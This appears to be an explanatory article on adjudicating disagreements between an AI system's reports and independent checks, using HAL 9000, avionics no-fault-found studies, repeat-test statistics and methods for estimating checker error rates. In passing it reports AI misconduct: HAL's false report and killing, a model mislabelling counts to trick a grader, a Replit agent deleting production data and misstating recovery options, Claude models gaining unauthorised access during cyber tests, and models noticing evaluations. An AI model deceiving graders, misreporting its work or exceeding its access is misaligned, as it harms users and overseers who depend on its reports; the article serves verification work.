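# Adjudicating disagreements between an AI system's self-reports and independent checks

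## The dispute and its possible explanations

When an AI system reports a problem and an independent check finds nothing, somebody has to decide which to believe. Most such disputes are ordinary. For example, a coding agent may report a flaw that the program's maintainer cannot reproduce, or a monitoring system may warn that a pump is about to fail when a mechanic finds it in good order. The AI may be mistaken or lying, or the person checking may have overlooked something. Many of the methods for settling these disputes come from engineers, who had to resolve similar disagreements between sensors, test benches and human inspectors long before AI systems could report in plain language.

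### The AE-35 unit

A well-known fictional dispute of this kind occurs in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft Discovery on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit in the antenna system that links the ship to Earth. According to Filmsite's *2001*, a scene-by-scene account of the film, HAL says the unit will go to "100 percent failure within seventy-two hours". The astronaut Dave Bowman goes outside, swaps the unit for a spare, tests the old one and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL calls this puzzling and proposes putting the unit back and letting it fail. Mission Control then reports that a twin 9000 computer on Earth has found HAL in error. The twin is a weak check on HAL because it shares HAL's design and worked from the same data. When Bowman asks HAL to explain the discrepancy, HAL answers that it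 "can only be attributable to human error".

HAL predicted that the unit would fail and said it would stay within its operating limits until then, so both sides should have expected it to pass a test before the failure. Bowman's test is evidence against HAL's prediction only to the extent that it could detect early signs of failure.

Arthur C. Clarke's novel, developed alongside the film, is clearer on this point. The ship's test set does look for signs of coming failure, and the unit passes even at a two hundred percent overload. Bowman suggests that HAL's fault predictor could have been wrong, while the second astronaut, Frank Poole, thinks an error in the test set is more likely. Mission Control has two 9000 computers on Earth, whose results match each other and contradict HAL's, and it also considers a fault elsewhere in the antenna circuits. HAL then predicts that the replacement unit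 will fail too, and admits that it cannot locate the fault. Mission Control is ordering HAL's disconnection when the antenna swings away from Earth. HAL announces that the unit has failed as predicted, and the crew apologise. They have little reason to, because HAL controls the antenna, and a failure that HAL could have caused does not show that its forecast was sound.

This second act is not in the film. There, the astronauts agree in private to put the unit back and to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working, but HAL kills Poole before they can learn the result.

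HAL's false report about the unit could have been a mistake or a lie. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes Kubrick telling an interviewer in 1969 that HAL "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility", which points to a mistake. Gary Varner, in Mind Matters' *2001*, reads the novel's HAL as a liar who murders Poole to cover up the lie. Readers still disagree even though the novel's narrator describes HAL's mind from the inside, which is more help than anyone judging a real AI system gets.

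The film's astronauts nearly draw the distinction between lying and being mistaken. Bowman takes HAL's willingness to have the unit reinstalled as a sign of integrity, because the trial would be the surest way to prove HAL wrong. Poole replies that this follows only if HAL knew it was wrong. A system's offer to be tested is therefore some evidence that it isn't lying, but almost none that it isn't mistaken.

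### Terms

A self-report is what an AI system says about its own state or conduct, or about equipment or work in its charge. HAL's warning about the AE-35 antenna unit is an example. A check is a test of that report by a person or program other than the AI, called the checker. Ground truth is whether the fault exists, which the AI and the checker may both be unable to observe directly. In HAL's case, it is whether the unit would have failed within three days if left alone.

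OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) uses two of these terms in a narrower sense. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce, on request, a "confession" after an answer, which is a self-report of how well the answer complied with its instructions. OpenAI uses "ground truth" to mean a definitive label from outside the model showing whether it followed an instruction, and no such label is available in many real tasks.

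Where ground truth is available, every report falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of cases in each.

| | AI reports a fault | AI reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault exists** | true report (*a*) | miss (*b*) |
| **No fault exists** | false alarm (*c*) | true all-clear (*d*) |

A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to report one that does. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the AI reports, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, *d*/(*c* + *d*). The base rate is the share of all examined items that have real faults, (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

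These fractions have different denominators, and it can be hard to tell which one a published figure is. OpenAI reports an average "false negative" probability of 4.4% across tests it designed to provoke misbehaviour, and defines a false negative as the model breaking its instructions and then not confessing. By that wording, the 4.4% is a share of all runs, *b* divided by the total. If the model broke its instructions in half the runs, it did not confess to 8.8% of its violations, and its sensitivity was about 91%. If it broke them in only a tenth of the runs, it did not confess to 44% of its violations, and its sensitivity was 56%.

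Specificity is hard to measure because it requires knowing that an item was sound in the first place. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, counted how often models confessed to traits that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to each of four such traits on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, a specificity of 80 to 82.5%. Two Qwen models did so on at most one of the 40. But one of the four traits was inventing citations, which a language model may well do without special training, so some of Llama's "false" confessions could be true.

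The checker has a sensitivity and a specificity too. In a live dispute, nobody can fill in either table, because the rows depend on whether the fault exists. People can see only that the AI reported a fault and the checker did not. Either the fault exists and the checker missed it, or no fault exists and the AI raised a false alarm.

### Seven explanations

Those two possibilities divide further according to how the disagreement came about:

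1. The fault is real and the check missed it. A mechanic inspects a pump with its casing on, and the crack is inside.
2. The fault is intermittent, meaning that it is real but shows itself only some of the time or under some conditions. A connector loses contact in the cold and works perfectly on a warm bench.
3. The AI has made an honest error: its report is false but agrees with what the AI represents as true. A monitoring system mistakes last month's log for today's and reports an outage.
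4. The AI is deceiving: its report contradicts what it represents as true and serves to make others believe something false. An agent that has run out of time blames a disk failure which its own records rule out.
5. The checker is faulty. A test set with a broken probe shows a green light for every unit that anyone connects to it.
6. The channel that feeds both sides is faulty. A worn sensor cable carries a voltage halfway between "on" and "off", which the AI's input circuit reads as on and the checker's as off.
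7. The two sides are answering different questions. An AI reports that a program crashes on an empty file, and the maintainer replies that nobody is supposed to give it one.

The AI was right if the check missed the fault or the fault is intermittent, and wrong if it made an honest error or was deceptive. If the checker is broken, a shared channel is bad, or the AI and the check answered different questions, the AI could be right or wrong. For example, a tester that passes everything will pass good units along with bad ones. More than one explanation can hold at once, since an AI may start with an honest error and then lie to defend it.

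Open-source projects now provide a large record of such disputes, because AI systems report bugs and human maintainers check them. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports, with and without AI involvement, from 101 projects. They sorted the maintainers' reasons for rejecting reports into six groups: misuse of the software, expected behaviour, failure to reproduce the bug, incorrect claims, matters out of scope, and others. An incorrect claim is an error by the reporter. When maintainers reject a report as expected behaviour or out of scope, the two sides seem instead to be answering different questions, since the program may do just what the report describes. Failure to reproduce the bug only restates the dispute, because it can result from a fault the maintainers missed, an intermittent fault or an honest error by the reporter.

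The check in these disputes often depends on the AI as well. Bug reports tend to include a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps meant to make the bug appear. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of others. A bad reproducer can leave a real bug unconfirmed. Many reports also get no verdict. Of 53 AI-discovered bugs that the researchers submitted themselves, maintainers had confirmed 37, rejected 2 and not yet ruled on 14. They had therefore confirmed 69.81% of all the bugs submitted and 94.87% of those they had ruled on.

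A reporter's reputation also goes out of date quickly. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% when the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. It was back to around 16% by April, and in October the maintainer described the reports as "high volume, high quality".

Some mismatches arise because each side looks for different things. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix. The agents tended to find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while the maintainers mostly fixed incomplete input handling and errors in a program's public interface. A panel of language models judged 85% of the agents' findings valid. Although that figure depends on AI judgment, the difference in the kinds of bugs makes it plausible that a maintainer could dismiss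 a correct report as unimportant.

Software bugs that tend to vanish when someone looks for them are common enough to have a name, "Heisenbugs". An engineer whose account appears in *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) examined the error logs of the spooler, a program that queues print jobs, on several dozen systems. When one copy of the program hit a fault, it stopped and a second copy retried the operation. Of 132 faults, one recurred on the retry. This was a single experiment on one program, so the rate may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a clean second run can be the usual result after a real fault.

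Honest error can be just as persistent. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to challenge the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. HAL's defence that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake would not rule out honest error either. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that a heuristic program works by cutting its searches short, which must leave it open to error, however low the probability.

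Learning the ground truth does not always settle why the AI was wrong. In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted data from a production database and then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data by hand and concluded that the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. The recovery showed that the data was not lost, but not which of his two explanations was right.

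### When the AI reports that all is well

In the reverse dispute, the AI reports no fault and the check finds one. The same seven explanations apply, with some of the roles exchanged. The AI may have missed a fault or the checker may have raised a false alarm, so the relevant figures are now the AI's sensitivity and the checker's specificity. A broken test set is now one that fails sound units. An intermittent fault can make both sides right at different times. For example, a network link may pass the AI's test at night and drop connections at noon. The two sides may also be answering different questions, as when an agent reports that every test passes but the customer finds that the program does not do the job. The worn cable explanation works as before, with the readings swapped.

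Deception is easier to suspect when an AI wrongly denies a fault than when it wrongly reports one, because an AI that has failed at a task has something to hide, whereas falsely reporting a fault requires a more particular motive. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway. OpenAI interprets this as an attempt to trick the grader. The model then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. In its own reading of a small experiment, OpenAI attributes almost all failures to confess to genuine confusion, where instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

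A dispute is usually easier to settle when the system reports no fault and the checker finds one than when the system reports a fault and the checker finds nothing. The checker can show other people a fault, and one repeatable crash is enough to refute the system's report that all is well. But no number of clean tests quite refutes a report of an intermittent fault, because the checker can only show that the search failed to find it.

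The check is easier to examine than the AI, so it makes sense to start by repeating it, working out what it could have detected, and measuring how often it is wrong. Those results can then be used to weigh the report against the check. If neither is clearly more likely to be right, swapping parts may locate the fault, and more sources of evidence may help if they are independent. The next step is to test the AI for deception and ask for evidence that would hold up even if it were lying. The equipment has to run in the meantime, so somebody must also decide what to do before the dispute is resolved.

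## Repeating the check and asking what it could have seen

Before anyone repeats the check, the two sides need to agree on what the AI claimed. "The export function is unreliable" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that release 3.2 writes an incomplete file about once in twenty attempts when a user exports more than two gigabytes while another export is running. The checker then knows which version to install, which conditions to recreate and what a failure would look like. The claimed rate also determines how many attempts a fair check needs. A prediction also needs a deadline, such as the three days HAL gave for the AE-35 unit to fail.

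The check should use the same version, inputs and conditions as the original report, and these are easy to get wrong. A similar dispute, though with human reporters, arose in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic said that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations had reproduced the problems at first. It eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the tool.

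InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons for this. Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the tool from the public, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation of the stale-session bug in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had intended to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Testing only fresh sessions would not have revealed the bug, however many were run.

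Another of the changes, an instruction to be less wordy, lasted only from April 16 to April 20. Anyone who used the current version on April 21 to try to reproduce a complaint from April 18 would have missed that fault, however careful the test was. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company's checks had found no problem, but they were poor grounds for implying this because of what they had left out.

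A clean result counts against a report only to the extent that the check could have detected the reported fault. A test that detects 95% of all faults may have no chance of detecting a crack that opens only at high altitude. So besides the test's overall sensitivity, the checker has to consider how often this test, run in this way, would detect the reported fault if it were there.

### Faults that the workshop cannot find

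Aircraft mechanics have had this problem for decades. Many aircraft systems contain built-in tests, circuits and software that monitor the equipment and report apparent faults. Mechanics often look for a reported fault and find nothing. *A Rationale and Approach for Defining and Structuring Testability Requirements* (Klion, 1985), a US Air Force report, defines two versions of this outcome. A "cannot duplicate" occurs when the built-in test indicates a fault but technicians working at the aircraft then find no sign of it. A "retest OK" occurs when one level of maintenance detects a fault and traces it to a unit, but the next level up, such as a workshop, cannot confirm it.

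The engineer Louis Ungar points out in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that a cannot-duplicate event requires someone to repeat a test, whereas a retest OK compares two different tests, so it can happen even if the unit never changes. Klion notes that the workshop's equipment is sometimes less precise than the built-in test it is supposed to verify.

Ungar uses "no fault found" for any unit that passes its first test at the repair depot, and sorts the possible causes as follows:

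| Ungar's category | Causes |
|---|---|
| False alarm | operator error; design errors in the equipment or its built-in test; passing disturbances from the environment; errors by test equipment or staff; removal of the wrong unit |
| Intermittent failure | bad connectors, solder joints, circuit boards or components; a transient failure of the circuit; a lasting failure of the built-in test |
| Indeterminate | failures that need conditions the depot cannot create, such as high altitude; failures of the whole system that no single unit shows; a depot tester that is itself inaccurate |

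His "false alarm" covers any case in which the depot has nothing to repair in the unit, not only reports of faults that do not exist. One of his examples is a circuit that tells the time from the position of a clock's hands and announces "12:00 noon" at midnight. He classifies a complaint about it as a false alarm because the circuit works as designed, though most users would say that it had a fault. Similarly, according to a 2005 report in Avionics Magazine, Delta's pilots sometimes reported failures of a communications unit when a ground station was out of service. They were right that something had failed, even though the unit was fine.

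Ungar takes twelve causes of cannot-duplicate events from an earlier Air Force study and counts ten of them as false alarms. Simpson and Sheppard, in *Analysis of False Alarms During System Design*, describe what appears to be the same list, drawn from more than 22,000 maintenance events, but say the study designated only five as false alarms. Any percentage of false alarms depends heavily on which causes are counted.

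Ungar estimates that false alarms make up 40 to 77% of failed system tests. He calculated this range with Bayes' rule from assumed error rates, not counts of real cases. He then uses 60% as a working figure and concludes that 71.4% of the units reaching a depot are false alarms. But he miscounts the extra units that mechanics remove when they cannot tell which of two or three is faulty. His stated rates give 115 units per 100 system failures, not 140, which lowers the share to about 65%.

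Ungar cites US Navy figures for the F/A-18 fighter as real-world support. False alarms accounted for 75% of its cannot-duplicate events, and in some cases for more than 83% of returned units. But Simpson and Sheppard argue that measuring false alarms in the field requires a thorough post-mortem of every event, and Ungar does not say whether the Navy did any. Simpson and Sheppard suggest using the cannot-duplicate rate as an upper limit on false alarms instead, since it also includes real faults that nobody could reproduce.

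Others in the industry think more of the faults are real. Kirk Weber of the avionics maker Collins told Avionics Magazine that about 35% of the equipment arriving at its shops tested as no fault found (NFF). He attributed up to two-thirds of those cases to airlines removing the wrong part, and called the rest "NFF yet", meaning that the fault was intermittent or the standard test had missed it. NCMS's *Reducing No Fault Found and Improving Operational Availability* attributes NFF results in US military electronics mainly to intermittent faults, which conventional test equipment was not designed to detect. NCMS was arguing for specialised testers, so it had a reason to emphasise such faults. Ungar puts the intermittent share of NFF units at only about 17%.

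### Two readings of a 96% pass rate

A pass rate cannot settle this kind of disagreement, as a dispute over a car part shows. In *Physics-of-Failure Assessment of a Cruise Control Module*, Kimseng, Hoit and colleagues (1999) studied a module that had drawn complaints for five years. Drivers said that the cruise control sometimes would not engage, or that the car sometimes accelerated past the set speed. More than 96% of the modules that customers returned as faulty passed the manufacturer's bench tests.

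Kimseng and colleagues concluded that the bench was unlike a car and that the manufacturer's tests, as run, could not assess the real failures. Ungar thinks they may have misread the 96% figure. Drivers can easily misuse or misunderstand a cruise control, so many of the returned modules could have been good. He also considers 96% not far from the 71.4% he calculated for false alarms in general.

Both readings predict a high pass rate, because a bench that cannot detect a fault passes good and bad modules alike. Separating them requires a different test or following the units after they return to service. The case for an inadequate bench is somewhat stronger here, since Kimseng and colleagues tried to induce and analyse the failures, whereas Ungar was comparing percentages. But even a faulty design does not show how many of the returned modules were bad.

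*Intermittent Fault Detection and Isolation System* (2008) reports a trial of the first approach. Researchers took several dozen electronic boxes that had tested as no fault found more than once and put them through a new tester designed to detect intermittent circuits. The tester found at least one intermittent fault in nearly every box. The boxes had a history of repeated complaints, so the result does not carry over to every unit that passes a test. It also did not yet show that the faults had caused the complaints. To test this, the researchers repaired the boxes, returned them to service and began monitoring whether they came back less often.

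The Air Force master's thesis *Aircraft Avionic System Maintenance Cannot Duplicate and Retest-Ok Analytical Source Analysis* (Gemas, 1983) provides evidence of both kinds from a year of records at three F-16 fighter wings. For one radar unit, technicians at the aircraft could not duplicate the problem in 354 of 760 cases (46.6%). In the workshops, 138 of 583 units (23.7%) retested OK.

The share of units that retested OK in the workshop varied by test station. Among the seven stations that Gemas could identify, it ranged from 6.5% to 35.3%, a spread too wide to be due to chance. Even at a single base, one station passed 17.5% and another 31.9%. Some stations may have missed faults that others would have caught, or failed units that others would have passed. They may also have received different units, because nobody assigned the work at random, and Gemas suggests that the age of the aircraft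 and of the equipment could have contributed.

Gemas also looked at what happened to units after technicians cleared them. In 129 cases a repair followed later, and in 58 of those the problem had been written up again on the same day. Gemas's conclusion that clearing a unit had only a 50% chance of being right overstates the problem, because the 129 cases include only units that went on to need a repair. They are about 26% of all 492 cannot-duplicate and retest-OK results for the radar unit, and the same-day cases are about 12%. The records were also messy, with some units apparently removed two or three times without being reinstalled. Still, a complaint that returns the same day is good evidence that the first clean test missed something.

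Airlines and manufacturers use the same idea when they track units by serial number. If a unit keeps coming back, Collins labels it "rogue" and gives it tests it would not normally get, including thermal shock.

The experts disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Thomas, Ayers and Pecht (2002), in *The "Trouble Not Identified" Phenomenon in Automotive Electronics*, advise manufacturers to treat every returned part as faulty unless they can verify another explanation, particularly when the product affects safety. (Michael Pecht also worked on the cruise-control study, so the two papers are not independent.) Ungar stresses the money that depots waste trying to repair working units. In his three worked examples, giving every unit a second, harsher test costs more than it saves, and he prefers to let an experienced technician guess which units to repair.

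Ungar's preference for guessing rests partly on an algebra error. He concludes that guessing is worthwhile for an avionics box, a computer board and a medical scanner, but with the formula corrected, it is worthwhile only for the avionics box. His objection to harsher tests still holds after the correction, but it depends on their cost, which he puts at $300 for the avionics box. Rerunning software under harsher conditions is often much cheaper, so the case for a second test is usually stronger for software.

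### How many clean runs are enough

A few clean runs are only weak evidence that an intermittent fault is absent. If the fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault that appears in 5% of runs, ten runs would all be clean about 60% of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

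| Share of runs in which the fault appears | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a rare fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the checker needs roughly 3 divided by *p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the report gives no rate, the checker can work backwards from the number of clean runs. After 20 clean runs, a fault that appears in 14% of runs or more would have had at least a 95% chance of showing up, but a rarer one might not have shown up. The probability that the report was false also depends on how likely the fault was before the check, so it is not the same as the 95%.

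These figures are valid only if every run had a chance of triggering the fault. Fifty-nine runs on a warm bench are no better than one if the connector fails only in the cold. In the Claude Code case, *p* was zero for any session that had not been idle for an hour, so no number of fresh sessions would have triggered the fault.

A decline in quality is harder to detect than a crash, because a system with no new fault also gets some tasks wrong. Suppose a coding model normally completes 80% of its tasks and a bad change reduces this to 77%. An evaluation that gives the old and new versions separate sets of tasks would need about 2,900 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce that number, but a few hundred would often still be too few.

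Repetition can also hide a fault. NASA's *False Alarm Mitigation Techniques* recommends preventing false alarms by having a built-in test report a fault only when a signal stays out of limits for a set time or several tests in a row find the same failure. Simpson and Sheppard warn that such rules can lead to missed faults. If a fault appears in 5% of independent runs, the chance of seeing it in both of two runs is 1 in 400. A maintainer who insists on seeing a bug twice in a row is therefore likely to dismiss a real one. A single failure should be enough evidence of a bug if the record rules out a problem with the test itself.

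Making a fault more frequent is often better than adding more runs. *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes Facebook's account of investigating why files occasionally went missing from a database. Engineers logged every step on every machine and narrowed the problem down to one computer, whose system logs showed no errors. The failures were sporadic until the engineers limited the program to a single thread, so that it did one thing at a time. One of the processor's cores then always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power, which should be 156, though it handled the 52nd power correctly. With a failure that anybody could repeat, the engineers eventually cut the code needed to trigger it from 430,000 lines to 60.

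Repeating a test on the same equipment can mislead in the other direction. The blog also quotes a Google paper about a processor core that encrypted data wrongly but made the matching error when decrypting it. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would pass every time, even though any other machine would decrypt the file to gibberish. So it makes sense to repeat the check under the original conditions first, to see whether the result recurs, and then change one condition at a time.

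Faults of this kind can affect the machines that AI systems run on. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor errors that manufacturing tests had not detected. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions attributed to graphics processors while Meta was training its Llama 3 model, and that Google's Gemini team reported them every week or two. An AI that reports that a machine produced a wrong result could therefore be right even if the machine's logs are clean.

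### Making an AI's report repeatable

An AI agent's report can depend on timing, random sampling and the context the agent worked in, and each of these affects what counts as a repeat.

Some faults depend on timing, such as when two processes sometimes write to the same file at once. The agent sees a corrupted file and reports it, and the maintainer then runs each process alone and finds nothing. Limiting the program to one thread helped Facebook's engineers, but here it would prevent the fault from occurring. The checker should instead run the two processes together under a heavy load and add short delays at different points to make a collision more likely.

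A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. A checker therefore needs to test the report separately from the fault it describes. If an agent reports a disk error after reading a log, the checker can test the disk and also give the agent the same log another twenty times. If the agent reports a disk error only once or twice, the original report was probably due more to chance than to the log. Twenty identical answers would show that the agent's reading is stable, but it could still be wrong, as it was when the agents unanimously reported a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist.

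Context includes everything the agent had in front of it when it made the report. Giving a new agent a one-line summary of the problem is a different test, because the fault may lie in something that happened much earlier in the session. To make a repeat possible, the agent or the software around it should save:

- the exact versions of the program under test, the model and the tool that runs the model, along with any standing instructions from the developer;
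- the full conversation, the files the agent had read and the results its tools had returned, in order;
- the sampling settings and, where the system has one, the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices;
- the time of each step, including idle periods, and what else was running;
- the state of files and databases before the failure, which may have altered them;
- the type of hardware and, if possible, the particular machine;
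- the raw output that the agent interpreted as a failure, and the number of attempts that succeeded as well as failed.

Even with all of this, the failure may not recur. In August and early September 2025, users reported erratic answers from Claude, which at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025). *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug's behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A saved seed would not have controlled for the surrounding operations or the debugging tools.

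Anthropic said, in a passage Willison quotes, that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will pass a run in which the model made a mistake and recovered. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not always examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. It is therefore better to save the evidence when the fault occurs, with the user's permission, than to look for it after a dispute has started.

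The same limits apply when an AI reports that all is well. An agent that runs a set of tests once has a 95% chance of missing a fault that appears in 5% of runs. If the customer's test then fails, the agent's records should show whether it ran the tests and under what conditions.

If nobody can reproduce a fault, records of the original failure may be the best evidence available. During the 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, the audit documented a shift in Claude's behaviour. Laurenzo didn't need to reproduce any failure, because the sessions came from the period and conditions that users were complaining about.

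## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A team that uses the same checker in many disputes can measure how often the checker errs. The team needs the checker's sensitivity for disputes where only the AI reports a fault, and its specificity for disputes where only the checker finds one.

### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to hide known faults among the items that the checker examines and count how many it finds. If an engineer plants 40 bugs in a program and a reviewer finds 34, the estimated sensitivity is 34/40, or 85%. Luck has a large effect on a sample of 40, though, and the 95% interval runs from about 71 to 93%. This is a score interval, the kind that appears in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US medical regulator's advice to makers of tests. If the checker finds a share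 *p* of *n* planted faults, the ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

It would take roughly 200 planted bugs to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way.

The engineer also needs to include items known to be sound, because a reviewer who flags everything would find all 40 bugs. Even if the reviewer passes all 40 sound items, the interval for specificity extends down to 91%.

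The 85% applies to real disputes only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the reviewer finds 95% of obvious bugs and 50% of subtle ones. If four-fifths of the planted bugs are obvious, the measured sensitivity will be about 86%. But if four-fifths of the real bugs are subtle, the reviewer will find only 59% of them. The FDA calls this problem spectrum bias. Its example is a medical study that includes very healthy and severely ill people but leaves out the harder cases in between. Planting more bugs of the same sort does not reduce the bias. Intermittent faults are especially easy to leave out, since an engineer who plants a bug usually checks that it causes a failure.

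The test also depends on the reviewer treating planted bugs like any others. People who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, and an AI checker may recognise an artificial case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Items chosen as sound can also contain faults that nobody knew about, and a reviewer who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm.

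Faults from past incidents can sometimes replace planted ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

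The 95% interval for a score of four out of four goes down to about 51%. All four incidents came from tests that the same outside partner had built, so the score is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident. If Anthropic had planted test cases in the 141,000 transcripts, they could not have exposed the gap in the earlier search, because the missing transcripts were somewhere else, so test cases need to be added before the search begins.

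When the checker is a measuring instrument, engineers can calculate its error rates from its known inaccuracy. *Assessment of Health Monitoring Trustworthiness of Avionics Systems* (Ulansky, Machalin and Terentyeva, 2021) does this for equipment that tests aircraft navigation receivers. The equipment feeds a receiver a reference signal and measures the error in the receiver's calculated bearing. Both the signal and the measurement vary at random, so when the true error is near the allowed limit, the equipment can fail a good receiver or pass a bad one. For example, if the limit is 1 degree, a receiver with a true error of 0.9 degrees is good, but if the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the equipment will fail it about 16% of the time.

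Ulansky and colleagues found that false alarms and misses remained even when the reference signal was perfectly steady. Such calculations cover only the kinds of error the engineers included in their model.

### Comparing two reviewers

Planting faults is laborious, and nobody can plant a kind of fault they have not thought of. Another method uses the real faults already in the program. Two reviewers examine the program separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many faults both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

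Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found 10 of A's 20 faults, which suggests that B has a sensitivity of 50%. If B's 15 faults are half of the total, there are 30. In general, the estimated total is

*N* = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves about 5 of the estimated 30 unseen. The estimate is rough because the counts are small. One common type of 95% interval runs from about 26 to 42 total faults, so about 1 to 17 could be unseen.

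The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that no group of faults is much harder to find than the rest. Suppose the program has 30 faults that either reviewer could find and another 30, such as timing faults, that neither can find by reading the code. The reviewers could produce lists of 20 and 15 faults with 10 in common. The formula would again give 5 unseen faults, when there are 35. Two copies of the same language model are likely to have this problem because they tend to overlook the same things.

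False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five findings on each list were false and none of them matched, the reviewers would have found only 15 and 10 real faults, with 10 in common. The formula would then give a total of 15 faults, all of them already found. Failing to notice that two differently worded reports describe the same bug would also inflate the total, as would dividing the program between the reviewers, who would then have little chance of finding the same faults. Somebody therefore has to confirm and match the findings before counting them, and that person can make mistakes too.

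Ulansky and colleagues cite a 2004 study that used this method to estimate how many cases two or more automatic classifiers had missed. That estimate also required the classifiers to be independent.

### Estimating error rates without ground truth

The two-reviewer method needs someone to remove the false alarms. Other statistical methods estimate misses and false alarms together, without anyone knowing which items are faulty. They treat whether each item is faulty as unknown and look for the error rates that best explain who agreed with whom.

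Dawid and Skene published the best-known of these methods in 1979, for cases in which several observers classify the same items, such as doctors assessing the same patients. It starts with a provisional answer for every item, which could be the majority's. It then repeats two steps until the figures settle:

1. Treat the current answers as correct and calculate each observer's sensitivity and specificity, along with the base rate.
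2. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, giving more weight to the more accurate observers.

The second step uses two products. The first is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity of each observer who flagged the item and by (1 − sensitivity) of each observer who passed it. The second is (1 − base rate) multiplied by (1 − specificity) of each observer who flagged the item and by the specificity of each observer who passed it. The probability of a fault is the first product divided by the sum of the two. A careless observer gradually loses influence, without anyone looking up the correct answers.

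With one group of items, this needs at least three observers. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two are enough if they examine two groups of items with different base rates. As an invented example, suppose an AI and a checker each examine 1,000 modules of new code and 1,000 modules of mature code:

| Result | New code | Mature code |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a fault | 258 | 72 |
| Only the AI finds a fault | 222 | 198 |
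| Only the checker finds a fault | 52 | 43 |
| Neither finds a fault | 468 | 687 |

The counts from the new code alone cannot show whether to trust the AI or the checker, because they are consistent with either one being perfect. If the checker is perfect, 310 modules are faulty, and the AI found 258 of them (83%) and raised 222 false alarms. If the AI is perfect, 480 modules are faulty, and the checker found 258 of them (54%) and raised 52 false alarms.

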